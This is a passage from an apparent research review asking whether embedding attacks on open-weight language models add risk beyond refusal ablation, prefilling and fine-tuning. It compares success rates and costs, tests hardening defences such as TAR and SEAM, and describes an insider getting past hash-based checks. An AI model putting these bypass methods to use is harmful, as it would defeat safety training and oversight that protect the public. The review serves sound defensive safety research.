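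Prefixes did much better when the model already had the skill. Another model had learned four tasks, but its input didn't indicate which one to perform, so it got each right about a quarter of the time. A suitable prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%. With a prefix, a deeper model combined two of these skills to perform a task it had never seen, with 93% accuracy. But when the new task was to count how often each digit appears, the prefix reached only 1%. In another test on the counting task, a small adapter with the same number of trainable parameters as the prefix scored 92%, while the prefix scored 0%.

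A prefix therefore seems to select or combine skills the model already has. Petrov and colleagues take successful adversarial prompts as evidence that safety training masks unwanted skills without removing them. The results for prefilling fit this view.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, found a similar limit by a different argument. They trained small networks to predict flips of coins with random biases. A well-trained network predicts as if it starts with no idea of the bias and narrows it down with each flip, and a prompt counts as extra evidence. Six optimised vectors were enough to make the network predict a coin with a bias of 0.2 as well as possible, and they worked better than the best six ordinary tokens. But no prompt method produced optimal predictions for a coin that was equally likely to have a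 bias of 0.2 or 0.8, while fine-tuning the weights could. More evidence narrows the likely biases to a single value, and this task required the network to treat two widely separated values as likely.

### How far the limits reach

These results leave open whether embedding attacks can teach a model anything. The rule about attention weights holds only within one layer, as *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) also notes. A prefix that shifts the first layer's output changes the second layer's input, and so its attention. Petrov and colleagues show that this effect is still narrower than what fine-tuning can do, but they tested mostly toy models and leave open how far the limits apply to large ones. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes their explanation. In its experiments, prefixes changed attention patterns significantly, and longer prefixes changed them more,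 but they still performed badly. The two accounts may be compatible, since taking attention away from the request also changes the pattern. Both papers report that prefix-tuning underperforms.

The redundancy argument may not apply to soft prompts placed after the input, which is where Schwinn and colleagues put theirs. Petrov and colleagues say that their results do not necessarily cover this placement. In the deeper layers, the activations at those positions depend on the preceding request, so the vectors no longer pull the output towards a fixed point. Whether this makes them more powerful is an open question.

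Some theorems seem to show the opposite. The survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) reports that a frozen model with the right prefix can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences. Petrov and colleagues, who proved a result of this kind in later work, point out that it requires suitable pretrained weights, whereas an attacker has to use the weights the developer released. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove that even a single attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate a very wide class of functions given the right soft prompt.

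The proof makes the layer imitate a kernel estimator, which predicts a function's value at one point by averaging known values at nearby points. Whoever builds the prompt must already know what the function should return. The vectors then hold the answers and the model looks them up, which requires a longer prompt, larger vectors and a larger model. An attacker who could write a weapon design into the vectors this way would already have the design. So the theorem shows how much a soft prompt can hold, but not that an attacker can use one to learn something new.

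*Prefix-Tuning* (2021) reports that performance on language tasks dropped significantly when the researchers tuned vectors only at the embedding layer instead of at every layer. It ranks embedding-only tuning between ordinary prompts and full prefix-tuning. An embedding attack also tunes vectors only at the embedding layer, so it should be weaker than the prefixes that failed to teach small models to count.

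If a model has the knowledge to answer a harmful request, an embedding attack can bring the answer out, but so can fine-tuning and usually ablation. If the model lacks that knowledge, fine-tuning on suitable data may supply it, while an embedding attack probably can't. Embedding attacks therefore add no category of request that the other methods can't handle. They do have a smaller advantage over fine-tuning, which can make a model lose knowledge, because they leave the weights unchanged. Ablation largely cancels this advantage because it reduces the model's abilities so little.

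### Routes that need no optimisation

Prefilling strengthens the redundancy argument because it requires even less than ablation does. Struppek and colleagues tested it on 50 models in a February 2026 study and found that larger models were generally no harder to attack than smaller ones in the same family. An attacker doesn't need all 23 kinds of opening. For the six large recent models they highlight, the best single kind succeeded on between 74% and more than 90% of requests, except on Qwen3-Next Thinking, where it succeeded on about 32%. An opening tailored to that model raised the success rate to 54.8%, and ending its reasoning early raised it to 83.8%.

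Prefilling can make a model less capable. The general-purpose openings that worked on gpt-oss-120b skipped its reasoning stage, and nearly all of them lowered its score on a set of mathematics problems from 96.2% by 10 to 54 percentage points. Struppek and colleagues then wrote an opening for this model that succeeded on 92.2% of harmful requests and lowered the mathematics score by only 4.8 points. The two Qwen3-Next models' scores fell little or not at all with most openings.

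Struppek and colleagues also compared prefilling with abliterated versions of three models, giving each abliterated model every request five times. The abliterated versions gave harmful answers to 78.2% of requests for Qwen3-Next Thinking, 91.6% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 98.3% for gpt-oss-120b. Another language model judged which method gave the clearer and more complete answers. It rated prefilling higher in 86.9% of cases for gpt-oss-120b, but rated the abliterated version higher in 85.8% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. An attacker can try both methods and keep the better answer, so to add risk, an embedding attack has to beat the better of the two on each request.

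Many attackers don't have to modify a model themselves, because they can download one of the thousands of altered models that Casper and colleagues counted. Instructions for abliteration have been public since 2024, and people soon alter new models. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and an abliterated version existed by the following February at the latest. People could also share universal vectors, in a much smaller file, but users would need software that accepts vectors as input.

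### What redundancy takes for granted

The argument so far assumes that other attacks, such as fine-tuning and refusal ablation, keep working. Nearly all of the evidence comes from models whose main internal safeguard is refusal training. For example, none of the 13 models that Arditi and colleagues ablated had circuit breaking. Embedding attacks work against that defence, but prefilling rarely does. Varied refusal training can also weaken ablation, and some developers now try to build models that resist fine-tuning. If one model's defences stopped all of these other attacks but not embedding attacks, embedding attacks would no longer be redundant for that model. Even then, an attacker could switch to an unprotected model of similar ability, so the embedding attack would matter only if the hardened model were clearly better than the alternatives.

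The argument also assumes that attackers can use fine-tuning or refusal ablation. A method can add little for experts and still change what other people do, as ablation did. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues could reasonably say that it added little for anyone who knew how to fine-tune. Others soon published instructions and ready-made "abliterated" models, which people with no training skills can use. The same could happen with embedding attacks if someone built an easy tool for them, although that tool would now have to compete with abliterated models.

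The other methods also miss some requests. Dubey and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings and got a harmful answer to each of their 100 requests on all six models, which neither refusal ablation nor the removal of safety neurons did. They also list requests on which, they say, every other method failed in every model. That can't be literally true, because in their own results soft prompts succeeded on all 100 requests for SmolLM3-3B. They also made more than 20 attempts with noise on some requests and counted partly harmful answers as successes. Their result is still the most direct evidence that changing the input vectors can succeed where changing the model fails. The comparison included neither fine-tuning nor prefilling, so it can't show how many of those requests would still fail for an attacker who had tried every other method.

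## Cost, skill and reversibility compared

Even if fine-tuning or refusal ablation can get the same answers, an embedding attack could still add risk by costing less, requiring less skill or leaving fewer traces. The difference has to be large enough to matter, though. Someone with a suitable computer and a free afternoon gains almost nothing from an attack that takes one minute instead of ten.

The table compares embedding attacks with refusal ablation, fine-tuning and downloading a model someone else has altered. "M" marks a result that researchers measured or documented in an experiment, often on only one or two models. "I" marks an inference from how the method works.

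| | Embedding attack | Refusal ablation | Fine-tuning | Downloading a modified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up cost | None for a soft prompt made for one request (I); noise needs a trial to find its strength (M) | About ten times as long as noise to a first harmful answer, on small models (M); under $5 for a 70B model (M) | Under $200 for a 70B model in 2023 (M) | None beyond downloading a model (I) |
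| Cost per request | A new search for each soft prompt (M); 1.4 to 9 tries on average for noise (M) | Similar to noise (M) | One ordinary answer (I) | One ordinary answer (I) |
| Memory | Soft prompts need less than fine-tuning (M); noise needs enough to run the model (I) | Enough to run the model, for the original version (I) | More than soft prompts (M) | Enough to run the model (I) |
| Data | A target opening for each soft prompt (M); a few sample requests for noise (M) | 160 harmful and 160 harmless requests, without answers (M) | 64 harmful examples for a 70B model (M) | None (I) |
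| Skill | Moderate for soft prompts, lower for noise (I) | Moderate, lower with shared tools (I) | Moderate, with some trial and error (I) | Low (I) |
| Output quality | Fluent but sometimes off topic (M); noise also produces gibberish (M) | Close to the original model's (M) | High, but bad settings can ruin the model (M) | Depends on how somebody altered it (I) |
| Persistence | One request, unless the attacker reuses the vectors (I) | Permanent or switchable (I) | Permanent, or removable if it is an adapter (I) | Permanent (I) |
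| Ease of sharing | Tiny file, but needs special software (I) | Ordinary model file, or one tiny vector (I) | Ordinary model file, or an adapter (I) | Thousands are already online (M) |

The embedding-attack column covers both soft prompts, which the attacker has to optimise, and random noise, which needs no optimisation. With random noise, the attacker adds random numbers to the request's embeddings, runs the model, and draws new numbers if it refuses.

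Few options suit a novice better than downloading a modified model, because whoever altered it has already done the set-up work. The skill ratings are all inferences, because none of the experiments behind the table included beginners trying the methods.

### Six models on one graphics card

The best evidence on cost comes from Dubey and colleagues, who tested embedding attacks and changes to the model on the same requests and hardware. They used six models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, 100 harmful requests, and one A100, a data-centre graphics card with 80 GB of memory. Each method had 20 runs per request and succeeded if at least one run gave a harmful answer.

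The tests covered soft prompts, random noise, an improved version of the text attack GCG, a method that blends in activations from a harmless request, and a method that prunes (switches off) neurons involved in refusal. They also covered a newer version of refusal ablation that uses gradients to find what to remove.

| Model | No attack | Soft prompt | Refusal ablation | Neuron pruning | Random noise | GCG variant | Activation blending |
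|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 58% | 92% | 87% | 100% | 44% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13% | 95% | 94% | 96% | 100% (93% within 20 runs) | 78% | 59% |
| Phi-4-mini | 16% | 75% | 96% | 92% | 100% | 65% | 49% |
| GLM-4-9B | 56% | 88% | 93% | 93% | 100% | 77% | 68% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 97% | 100% | 98% | 85% | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 70% | 89% | 95% | 100% | 95% | 85% |
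| Mean | 48% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 91.3% | 100% | 75.2% | 61.0% |

SmolLM3 and Mistral comply with nearly every request even without an attack, so they are a poor test of how well an attack removes refusals. Without them, the mean falls to 23% for no attack and 79% for soft prompts, and stays at about 94% for ablation. The gap between soft prompts and ablation is therefore slightly wider among the models that refuse.

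On Mistral, every method except noise did worse than asking plainly. Soft prompts did worst, at 70% compared with 99% for asking plainly. Optimising the input for an agreeable opening seems to have damaged answers that the model would have given anyway. The 70% doesn't show that Mistral resists attack, because a sensible attacker would ask plainly first and attack only after a refusal.

The noise results are more surprising, because the noise isn't aimed at anything. Dubey and colleagues report that the most effective noise ranged from 6% to about 240% of the average length of the prompt's embedding across the six models. They don't explain why a model can still understand a request after such a large change.

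### What the 100% includes

Noise gets a perfect score only if the attack can continue until it works. On five of the models, noise succeeded on every request within 16 runs. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it succeeded on 93 requests within 20 runs, and the other seven took up to 160 runs. If noise were limited to 20 runs like the other methods, its mean success rate would be 98.8%, and on Qwen it would trail soft prompts, neuron pruning and refusal ablation by one to three percentage points.

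The other methods may not have gained much from extra runs. Dubey and colleagues report that the 20 answers from each method were typically all of the same kind, and that more runs didn't raise the success rate. These methods made one fixed change per request or model and then sampled from it, while noise made a new change on every run. A closer comparison would have repeated the soft-prompt search from several starting points, or ablated several different directions, and counted a success if any of them worked.

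An answer counted as "unsafe" if it gave any part of what the request asked for, even if it then repeated the same harmful phrase over and over. Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model, sorted the answers, and the researchers read every one it labelled unsafe. The success rates therefore probably include few plain refusals, but they may include many useless answers.

The noise strength was chosen separately for each model by trying a range of strengths on a small sample of harmful requests and keeping the one that produced the most unsafe answers. If that sample came from the same 100 requests used in the main test, noise had a small advantage there. The reported timings also seem to leave out the time spent choosing the strength.

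Noise clearly breaks down refusals in these models. For Llama-3.1-8B, it succeeded on all requests within 16 runs, while the test without an attack, which also had 20 runs per request, succeeded on only 8%. It is less clear whether noise breaks down any important refusals that other methods leave intact.

The paper's own examples are not very alarming. It lists eight cases in which noise succeeded on a particular model and every other attack failed. Three requests account for seven of these cases, each on two or three models: a treatment plan for someone with AIDS, a guide to treating schizophrenia, and a bot that recommends investments. The eighth case is a request for a pornographic story. A model may be right to decline some of these requests, but answering them would give a person little ability to do anything dangerous.

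### Why soft prompts dropped to 58%

Soft prompts succeeded on 58% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B in this test, whereas Schwinn and colleagues reported 100% on every model they attacked in 2024. They didn't report a result for Llama-3.1-8B and used different requests, so some of the gap may reflect a harder target. But the scoring also differed in ways that favour the older result.

Both tests allowed 20 answers per request. In the 2024 test, each answer came from a different point in the search, so the attacker had 20 slightly different sets of vectors. In the 2026 test, all 20 answers appear to have come from the same final vectors and were usually of the same kind, so the attacker had closer to one chance than 20. A test that uses only the final vectors will also miss the best ones if they occur halfway through the search.

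The 2024 attack also used prefilling. Dubey and colleagues added no prefix to the request or the model's answer, so their vectors alone had to make the model agree. The tests used different judges too, and it's hard to tell which was stricter.

An attacker can copy the more generous procedure, so the older figure is still relevant to risk. But the attacker can also supply an opening to an ablated model or try several ablations. Comparing 100% for soft prompts in one paper with 92% for ablation in the other is therefore uneven, because only the soft prompts had this help.

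### How good the answers are

Hossain and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Unlike a count of successes, this score distinguishes a detailed answer from a vague one. Averaged over their 21 models, full fine-tuning scored 0.82, training a small adapter 0.81, and jailbreak-tuning 0.84. They describe the increase from the embedding attack as "comparatively mild" for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

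The low average score is consistent with the high success rates elsewhere, because a model could give at least one weakly harmful answer to most requests and still score low on average. But it suggests that an attacker who cares about the content of the answers gets more from fine-tuning.

Model size also affects how useful the answers are once a model stops refusing. After malicious attacks, a 0.6B model in the same study refused about as rarely as an 8B model from the same family, but scored 0.76 against 0.84 because its answers were less specific and less convincing. Four of the six models tested with noise have fewer than 8 billion parameters, so some of the successful noise attacks probably produced answers of little value.

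Fine-tuning can also damage a model's general abilities. When Hossain and colleagues chose settings only for the highest harmfulness score, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from 59% to 18%. An attacker has to notice this damage and choose better settings, which takes some skill and repeated training runs. Embedding attacks and ablation carry less of this risk. The larger models were still easy to fine-tune. An adapter trained on 64 harmful examples brought Llama-3-70B to 0.93, although the researchers searched through 30 configurations to find it.

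### When ablation becomes cheaper

Fine-tuning, refusal ablation and universal soft prompts cost something once, after which each request is cheap. Individual soft prompts and noise cost something every time. The comparison therefore depends on how many requests the attacker has:

total cost = set-up + requests × cost per request

On every model, noise took less than a minute on average to get a first harmful answer. Dubey and colleagues write that ablation took "an order of magnitude" longer because of its set-up time, but then took about as long per request as noise.

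Suppose, in round figures, that noise takes one minute per request with no set-up, and that ablation takes nine minutes to set up and then one minute per request. One request then takes one minute with noise and ten with ablation, while a hundred take 100 and 109 minutes. If the time per request really is the same, ablation always takes nine minutes longer in total, but that falls from 900% more time than noise for one request to 9% more for a hundred.

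For ablation to overtake, it has to be cheaper per request. The crossover is then at:

requests = extra set-up ÷ saving per request

Ablation may take less computation than noise. An ablated model usually gives the same kind of answer every time, so one run is enough, while noise took an average of 1.8 runs on Llama-3.1-8B. The difference didn't show up in the test because the graphics card processed 20 runs at once, but someone with a smaller card might have to do them one at a time.

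If each run takes one unit of time with either method, and ablation still takes ten times as long as noise to reach a first answer, then ablation's first answer takes 18 units, 17 of them for set-up. N requests take 1.8N units with noise and 17 + N with ablation, so ablation takes less total time from the 22nd request. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, where noise took nine runs on average, ablation takes less total time from the 12th request under the same assumptions.

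Soft prompts fall behind ablation sooner, because they took longer per request than an ablated model does. If each soft prompt took three minutes, ablation with nine minutes of set-up would take less total time from the fifth request onward. A universal soft prompt avoids the repeated search but also needs set-up, which makes it similar to ablation in how the attacker's time is spent.

These timings are averages over only the requests on which a method succeeded, so they omit the time spent on failures. For Llama-3.1-8B, soft prompts failed on 42 of the 100 requests and ablation failed on eight. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, the total time per success is 72% higher than the reported average for soft prompts and 9% higher for ablation.

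Sorting the answers also takes work, mostly in attacks that use noise. Stronger noise makes a model more likely to repeat itself, switch languages or write nonsense, and many runs still end in refusal. The researchers had 2,000 answers to sort for each model. An attacker needs to read through such output or have another model do it, while an ablated model gives one answer that usually either complies or doesn't.

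The original form of ablation probably takes less compute to set up than the one in this test, since it needs no gradients. Arditi and colleagues took about an hour to choose a direction for their largest models, which had 72 billion parameters, and less time for smaller ones. An attacker with one urgent request for a model that large might save that hour by using an embedding attack, but prefilling would also save it and needs no search.

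The amounts are small. If an A100 rents for $2 an hour, nine minutes cost 30 cents. Even for a 70B model, avoiding ablation saves at most about $5, which any attacker who could do serious harm with a language model can probably afford. The case that embedding attacks add risk would be stronger for a model too large to fine-tune on the attacker's hardware but not too large for an embedding attack, though even then the original form of ablation would probably fit.

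### Undoing the attack

An embedding attack doesn't change the weights, so the model's original refusal behavior returns on the next request unless the attacker supplies the vectors again. Dubey and colleagues list this as an advantage of noise, along with leaving the visible text of the request unchanged.

The other methods can be nearly as easy to undo. Removing an adapter restores the original model unless someone has merged the two. Ablation works equally well when applied to the activations, which leaves the weights unchanged. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* describes ablation as a change to the running model but writes it into the weights for its tests, and an attacker can do either. Someone who has edited the weights permanently can keep a copy of the original file or download it again.

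Reversibility mostly distinguishes embedding attacks from permanent edits, which an attacker can avoid. For many attackers, persistence is an advantage because they want to remove the refusals once and then use the model normally. They may also want to share the altered model with people who couldn't have altered it themselves.

Being able to switch an attack off could help someone who wants the original model's full abilities for most of the work. Ablation reduces the model's abilities so little that this rarely matters. It matters more after clumsy fine-tuning, but if the fine-tuning produced an adapter, the attacker can load it only for requests that the original model refuses.

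### Who gains from leaving no trace

Someone running a model at home has little need to hide changes to it, because nobody inspects the weights and the owner can delete an altered copy as easily as a file of vectors. If the police seized the computer, they would probably learn more from the saved requests and answers than from the state of the model.

Downloading a modified model may leave a record with the site that hosts it, and a model advertised as having no refusals looks more suspicious than an official release. An attacker who uses an embedding attack on the official release avoids this, but so does someone who ablates the official model at home.

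The person most likely to benefit from an embedding attack is an insider at an organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own computers. Suppose the organisation regularly computes a hash of the model file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. This check will detect an employee's edits to the weights, but it will miss altered embeddings supplied by an employee who can run code on the machine, because they leave the file unchanged.

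The check catches only permanent edits, so ablation of the running model would pass too, as would prefilling or an adapter that the employee loads and then removes. If the organisation also logs requests and answers, the log will show a harmful request followed by a harmful answer whichever method the employee used. After an embedding attack, the log wouldn't show how the employee got past the refusal, because the vectors don't appear in the text.

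File size could matter if the sites that host models began removing altered ones. Five universal vectors of 4,000 numbers each take up about 40 kilobytes at two bytes per number, while a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes. People could easily share the vectors by email or in a chat group. But a refusal direction for the same model is a single vector of about 8 kilobytes, and anyone with software that can access the model's internals could apply it to the official release.

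## Models hardened against fine-tuning or trained without dangerous material

Embedding attacks add little risk on ordinary open-weight models, because fine-tuning or refusal ablation nearly always works. Some researchers are now trying to build models that keep what they learned in pretraining but resist fine-tuning. Embedding attacks could add the most risk on these models, if they can still extract knowledge that fine-tuning no longer can. Other developers remove dangerous subjects from the training data, which should leave no dangerous knowledge for an embedding attack to extract.

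### Two defences against fine-tuning

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) and SEAM are two prominent defences against fine-tuning. Developers apply them to a finished chat model before releasing it.

TAR rehearses the attack. During training, a copy of the model goes through several steps of harmful fine-tuning, and TAR measures how far the copy now prefers harmful answers to refusals. It then adjusts the original weights so that the copy would have come out safer. If θ stands for the weights and attack(θ) for the weights after the simulated fine-tuning, TAR minimises

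L_TAR(θ) = average over simulated attacks of L(attack(θ))

where L is low when the attacked copy prefers to refuse. Another term keeps the model's behaviour on harmless text close to the original. The aim is to reach weights from which fine-tuning can't easily recover harmful behaviour.

SEAM lets the attacker train the model but tries to make the training ruin it. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of the loss on harmless ones. SEAM pushes the two in opposite directions by minimising their cosine similarity:

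L_SD = cos(g_h, g_b)

An attacker who fine-tunes on harmful answers with step size η changes the weights by −η·g_h. For a small step, the loss on harmless text then changes by about

−η · |g_h| · |g_b| · cos(g_h, g_b)

Suppose both gradients have length 2 and η is 0.01. Each harmful step would also lower the harmless loss by 0.02 if the cosine were 0.5, but would raise it by 0.04 if the cosine were −1. SEAM also trains the model directly to refuse and moves it away from harmful answers.

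The damage occurs only when somebody updates the weights along g_h. An embedding attack also computes a gradient, but with respect to the input vectors, and it doesn't change the weights. Ablation and prefilling don't follow g_h either. SEAM's trap should therefore not stop any of these attacks, although its extra refusal training might.

### Ablation against TAR and SEAM

In May 2026, Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested this for ablation and prefilling in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each defence and attacked the resulting models using three public sets of harmful requests. For ablation, they computed a refusal direction at each of the model's 32 layers and removed it from one layer at a time, at three strengths. They counted the attack as successful on a request if any of these 96 versions produced a harmful answer.

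| Requests | Model | No attack | Prefilling | Ablation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Plain | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
| AdvBench | Plain | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |
| HarmBench | Plain | 7% | 11% | 97% | 98% |
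| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% | 38% |

SEAM made the model refuse almost every request, but ablation raised the attack success rate to between 73% and 96%, not far below the rate on the plain model. TAR resisted attack better, but unevenly. Oddly, the TAR model complied with 29% of the HarmBench requests without any attack, four times as many as the plain model.

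Prefilling did badly on all three models, including the plain one. Kuo and colleagues used a single generic opening for every request, so this is weak evidence about what an attacker could do with a better opening.

Counting the best of 96 attempts favours ablation, by an amount that depends on the defence. Kuo and colleagues also picked one configuration in advance, using a separate set of requests. Against SEAM, that configuration succeeded on 58% of BeaverTails and 84% of AdvBench. It succeeded on only 8% of HarmBench, but five configurations were enough to reach 90%. An attacker can easily select configurations this way, and then doesn't have to sort through 96 answers to each request. Against TAR, one preselected configuration succeeded on between 6% and 40% of requests.

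The figures for TAR are also inconsistent. Ablation reaches 33% on HarmBench in the main results, but 77% in the breakdown by number of attempts, for what should be the same 96-way search. Five configurations picked at random reach 52% in that breakdown, so the two sets of figures can't both describe the same experiment. The gap is smaller on AdvBench, with 62% in the main results and 68% in the breakdown. In a later experiment in the same paper, ablation of a TAR model reaches 83% on BeaverTails, compared with 26% in the main results. Separately trained copies of the defence might explain some of these differences. Given these figures, TAR could be a real obstacle to ablation or a rather weak one.

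*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, tested two attacks that involve no training: refusal ablation, and a hostile system prompt combined with prefilling. It tried them on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a self-destructive safeguard (the same type of defence as SEAM), a small model with safety built into its pretraining, and Qwen3.5-9B. Harmful answers rose substantially, so a defence can hold up against fine-tuning and still fail against an attack that takes less compute.

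### Does fine-tuning really fail?

An embedding attack adds nothing if the attacker can fine-tune the hardened model after all. Kuo and colleagues compared fine-tuning and ablation on BeaverTails:

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Fine-tuning | Ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| With SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| With TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |

SEAM lowered the success rate of fine-tuning by only three percentage points. It is meant to make fine-tuning damage the model's other abilities, which the success rate doesn't measure. But an attacker doesn't need to risk that damage. A model with SEAM is clearly most vulnerable to ablation, which worked on 98% of the requests and lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by only 1.5 points.

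TAR reduced the success of fine-tuning by 26 points, but an attacker who searches for better settings may be able to undo much of that reduction. The TamperBench study by Hossain and colleagues included five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened. With TAR, the highest score under any attack fell from 0.88 to 0.76 on the study's harmfulness scale of 0 to 1. Every model in the study reached at least 0.74.

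Circuit breaking was one of the five. The 2024 embedding-attack papers left open whether fine-tuning also gets past this defence. In TamperBench, the circuit-breaking model refused roughly one time in ten after malicious attacks, about as rarely as the undefended model. Six of the seven malicious attacks were forms of fine-tuning, so fine-tuning must get past circuit breaking too. This rules out the best candidate from 2024 for a model on which only an embedding attack works.

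Hossain and colleagues also trained seven defences onto three models themselves. Some worked against a weak attacker: when the attacker could train for at most 64 steps on data that was only 2% harmful, a tuned version of Booster cut the harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack that trained an adapter, every model defended with Booster or with one implementation of TAR had a harmfulness score of 0.82 or higher. These defences seem to make fine-tuning harder for a careless or limited attacker, but hardly at all for one who can run a few dozen trials.

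### What TAR costs the model

TAR partly succeeds, but it seriously reduces the model's ability. On MMLU, the TAR model that Kuo and colleagues trained scored 47.4%, compared with 68.0% for the plain model and 63.0% for SEAM. On the harder MMLU-Pro, Hossain and colleagues measured about 18% for the TAR model released by its developers, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Wrongly formatted answers caused part of that drop, but the score was still only 24% when another language model graded the answers and ignored their format.

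Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, designed a measure that takes such losses into account. They fine-tune a model on hazardous material for 500 steps, test it every 100 steps, and add up the product of safety and capability over the whole run:

TRI = ∫ safety(t) × capability(t) dt

A model scores well only if it is safe and capable at the same time. The TAR model came last of eleven, scoring 0.145, while an undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. Over the run, the TAR model had a safety score of 0.917 and a capability score of 0.144.

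The safety score is the share of wrong answers on WMDP-Bio, a public test of biology knowledge related to weapons, with four options per question. Guessing would give 0.75. A score of 0.917 means that the model was right only about 8% of the time, much worse than guessing. The high score probably reflects a model that often failed to give a valid answer at all, which would make it useless to legitimate users as well as attackers.

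TAR's weakest point is therefore hard to identify. Ablation did better than fine-tuning in the one direct comparison, but TamperBench shows that fine-tuning with well-chosen settings can also defeat it. An attacker would probably use the plain Llama model instead, since it is more capable and easier to attack.

### Embedding attacks on hardened models

Kuo and colleagues did not test embedding attacks, but they found that ablation works on SEAM. This shows that the harmful knowledge is still in the model and that an attacker can reach it without using the gradient SEAM booby-traps, so an embedding attack would probably reach it too. But ablation left only 4% to 27% of the requests unanswered in the main results. An embedding attack could add at most that much, and fine-tuning or a better prefill might also answer some of those requests.

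An embedding attack has more room to improve on ablation against TAR, because ablation failed on 38% to 74% of requests in the main results. But it may not do better. TAR trains the model to keep refusing after its weights have shifted, and shifted weights change the activations in later layers, much as altered input vectors do, so some of the resistance could carry over to embedding attacks.

TamperBench is a direct test because it included both an embedding attack and a model with TAR. The embedding attack generally had a mild effect on models of this size, while a form of jailbreak-tuning scored highest on 14 of the 21 models.

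The comparison somewhat favored fine-tuning, though. Each fine-tuning attack got 40 trials with different settings on each model, while the embedding attack got only one, with the settings Schwinn and Geisler had used against circuit breaking. Hossain and colleagues limited it to one because each embedding run took about seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run. In Schwinn and colleagues' tests, the embedding attack had appeared to need less compute than fine-tuning, but this kind of embedding attack has to search again for every request. Tuning the embedding attack could well have raised its score, but would have taken even more compute.

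Embedding attacks may add the most against a model that resists both ablation and fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues built one by combining TAR, which trains a model against fine-tuning, with a similar step against ablation that they call abliteration-resistant tuning. On BeaverTails, fine-tuning then succeeded on 43.0% of requests and ablation on 67.0%. An embedding attack that succeeded on every request would beat ablation by 33 percentage points. Fine-tuning would presumably work on some of the requests where ablation fails, so the added risk would be smaller than that. In the same experiment, ablation failed on only 1% of requests to the plain model, 2% with SEAM and 17% with TAR alone, which left less for an embedding attack to add. The difference matters only if the combined model is also good enough that people would want to use it.

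### Models that never read the material

Filtering the training data is instead meant to keep the model from learning dangerous material, so that it has no such knowledge to protect from an attacker.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained some on unfiltered text and others on a version without documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons. The filter selected documents containing at least two terms from a technical word list, then used a small classifier to determine which of them to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The strongest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two listed terms, about 8% to 9% of the total.

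The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but scored close to chance on WMDP-Bio when the prompt left out the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. They write that several hundred steps or fewer consistently undo earlier safeguards. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning for far longer than models with circuit breaking, which lost its effect quickly even when the fine-tuning text was unrelated to biology.

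In a summary of the results, O'Brien (2026) says that fine-tuning can improve the filtered model's performance, although it stays well below that of the unfiltered model. Casper's statement, quoted by the University of Oxford, that the model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts" is therefore a little too strong.

Finding good training text is a bigger obstacle here than computing. O'Brien and colleagues point out that somebody who can fine-tune for 100 steps can almost certainly fine-tune for several thousand. But the WMDP test set and its accompanying documents reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they deliberately cover fairly harmless material. Truly dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble.

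### Can input vectors supply missing knowledge?

O'Brien and colleagues also ran an attack that closely resembles a universal embedding attack. They optimised changes to the model's internal vectors, at five depths from layer 0 to layer 30, to make it answer 32 sample questions correctly. They then tested the same changes on other questions.

O'Brien and colleagues found the attack "surprisingly effective" on multiple-choice questions, but it failed when the model had to answer the same kind of question without seeing the options. If the vectors had restored the model's knowledge of biology, they should have helped in both formats. The researchers suspect that the attack taught the model general tricks for multiple-choice tests, which can work without any knowledge of biology. A study that used only multiple-choice questions could easily have mistaken the attack's success for recovered knowledge.

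The result fits the evidence from prompt tuning that added vectors mostly select skills a model already has. The vectors are also small, and could hold at most as much as a short document. Five universal vectors for a 7B model take up about 40 kilobytes, while 300 million tokens of text take up over a gigabyte, at roughly four bytes per token.

If a short document, such as one working protocol, is all an attacker needs, they must already have it to encode it in the vectors, so they could paste it into the prompt instead. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract, so ordinary text supplied what filtering had removed, without optimisation or access to the weights.

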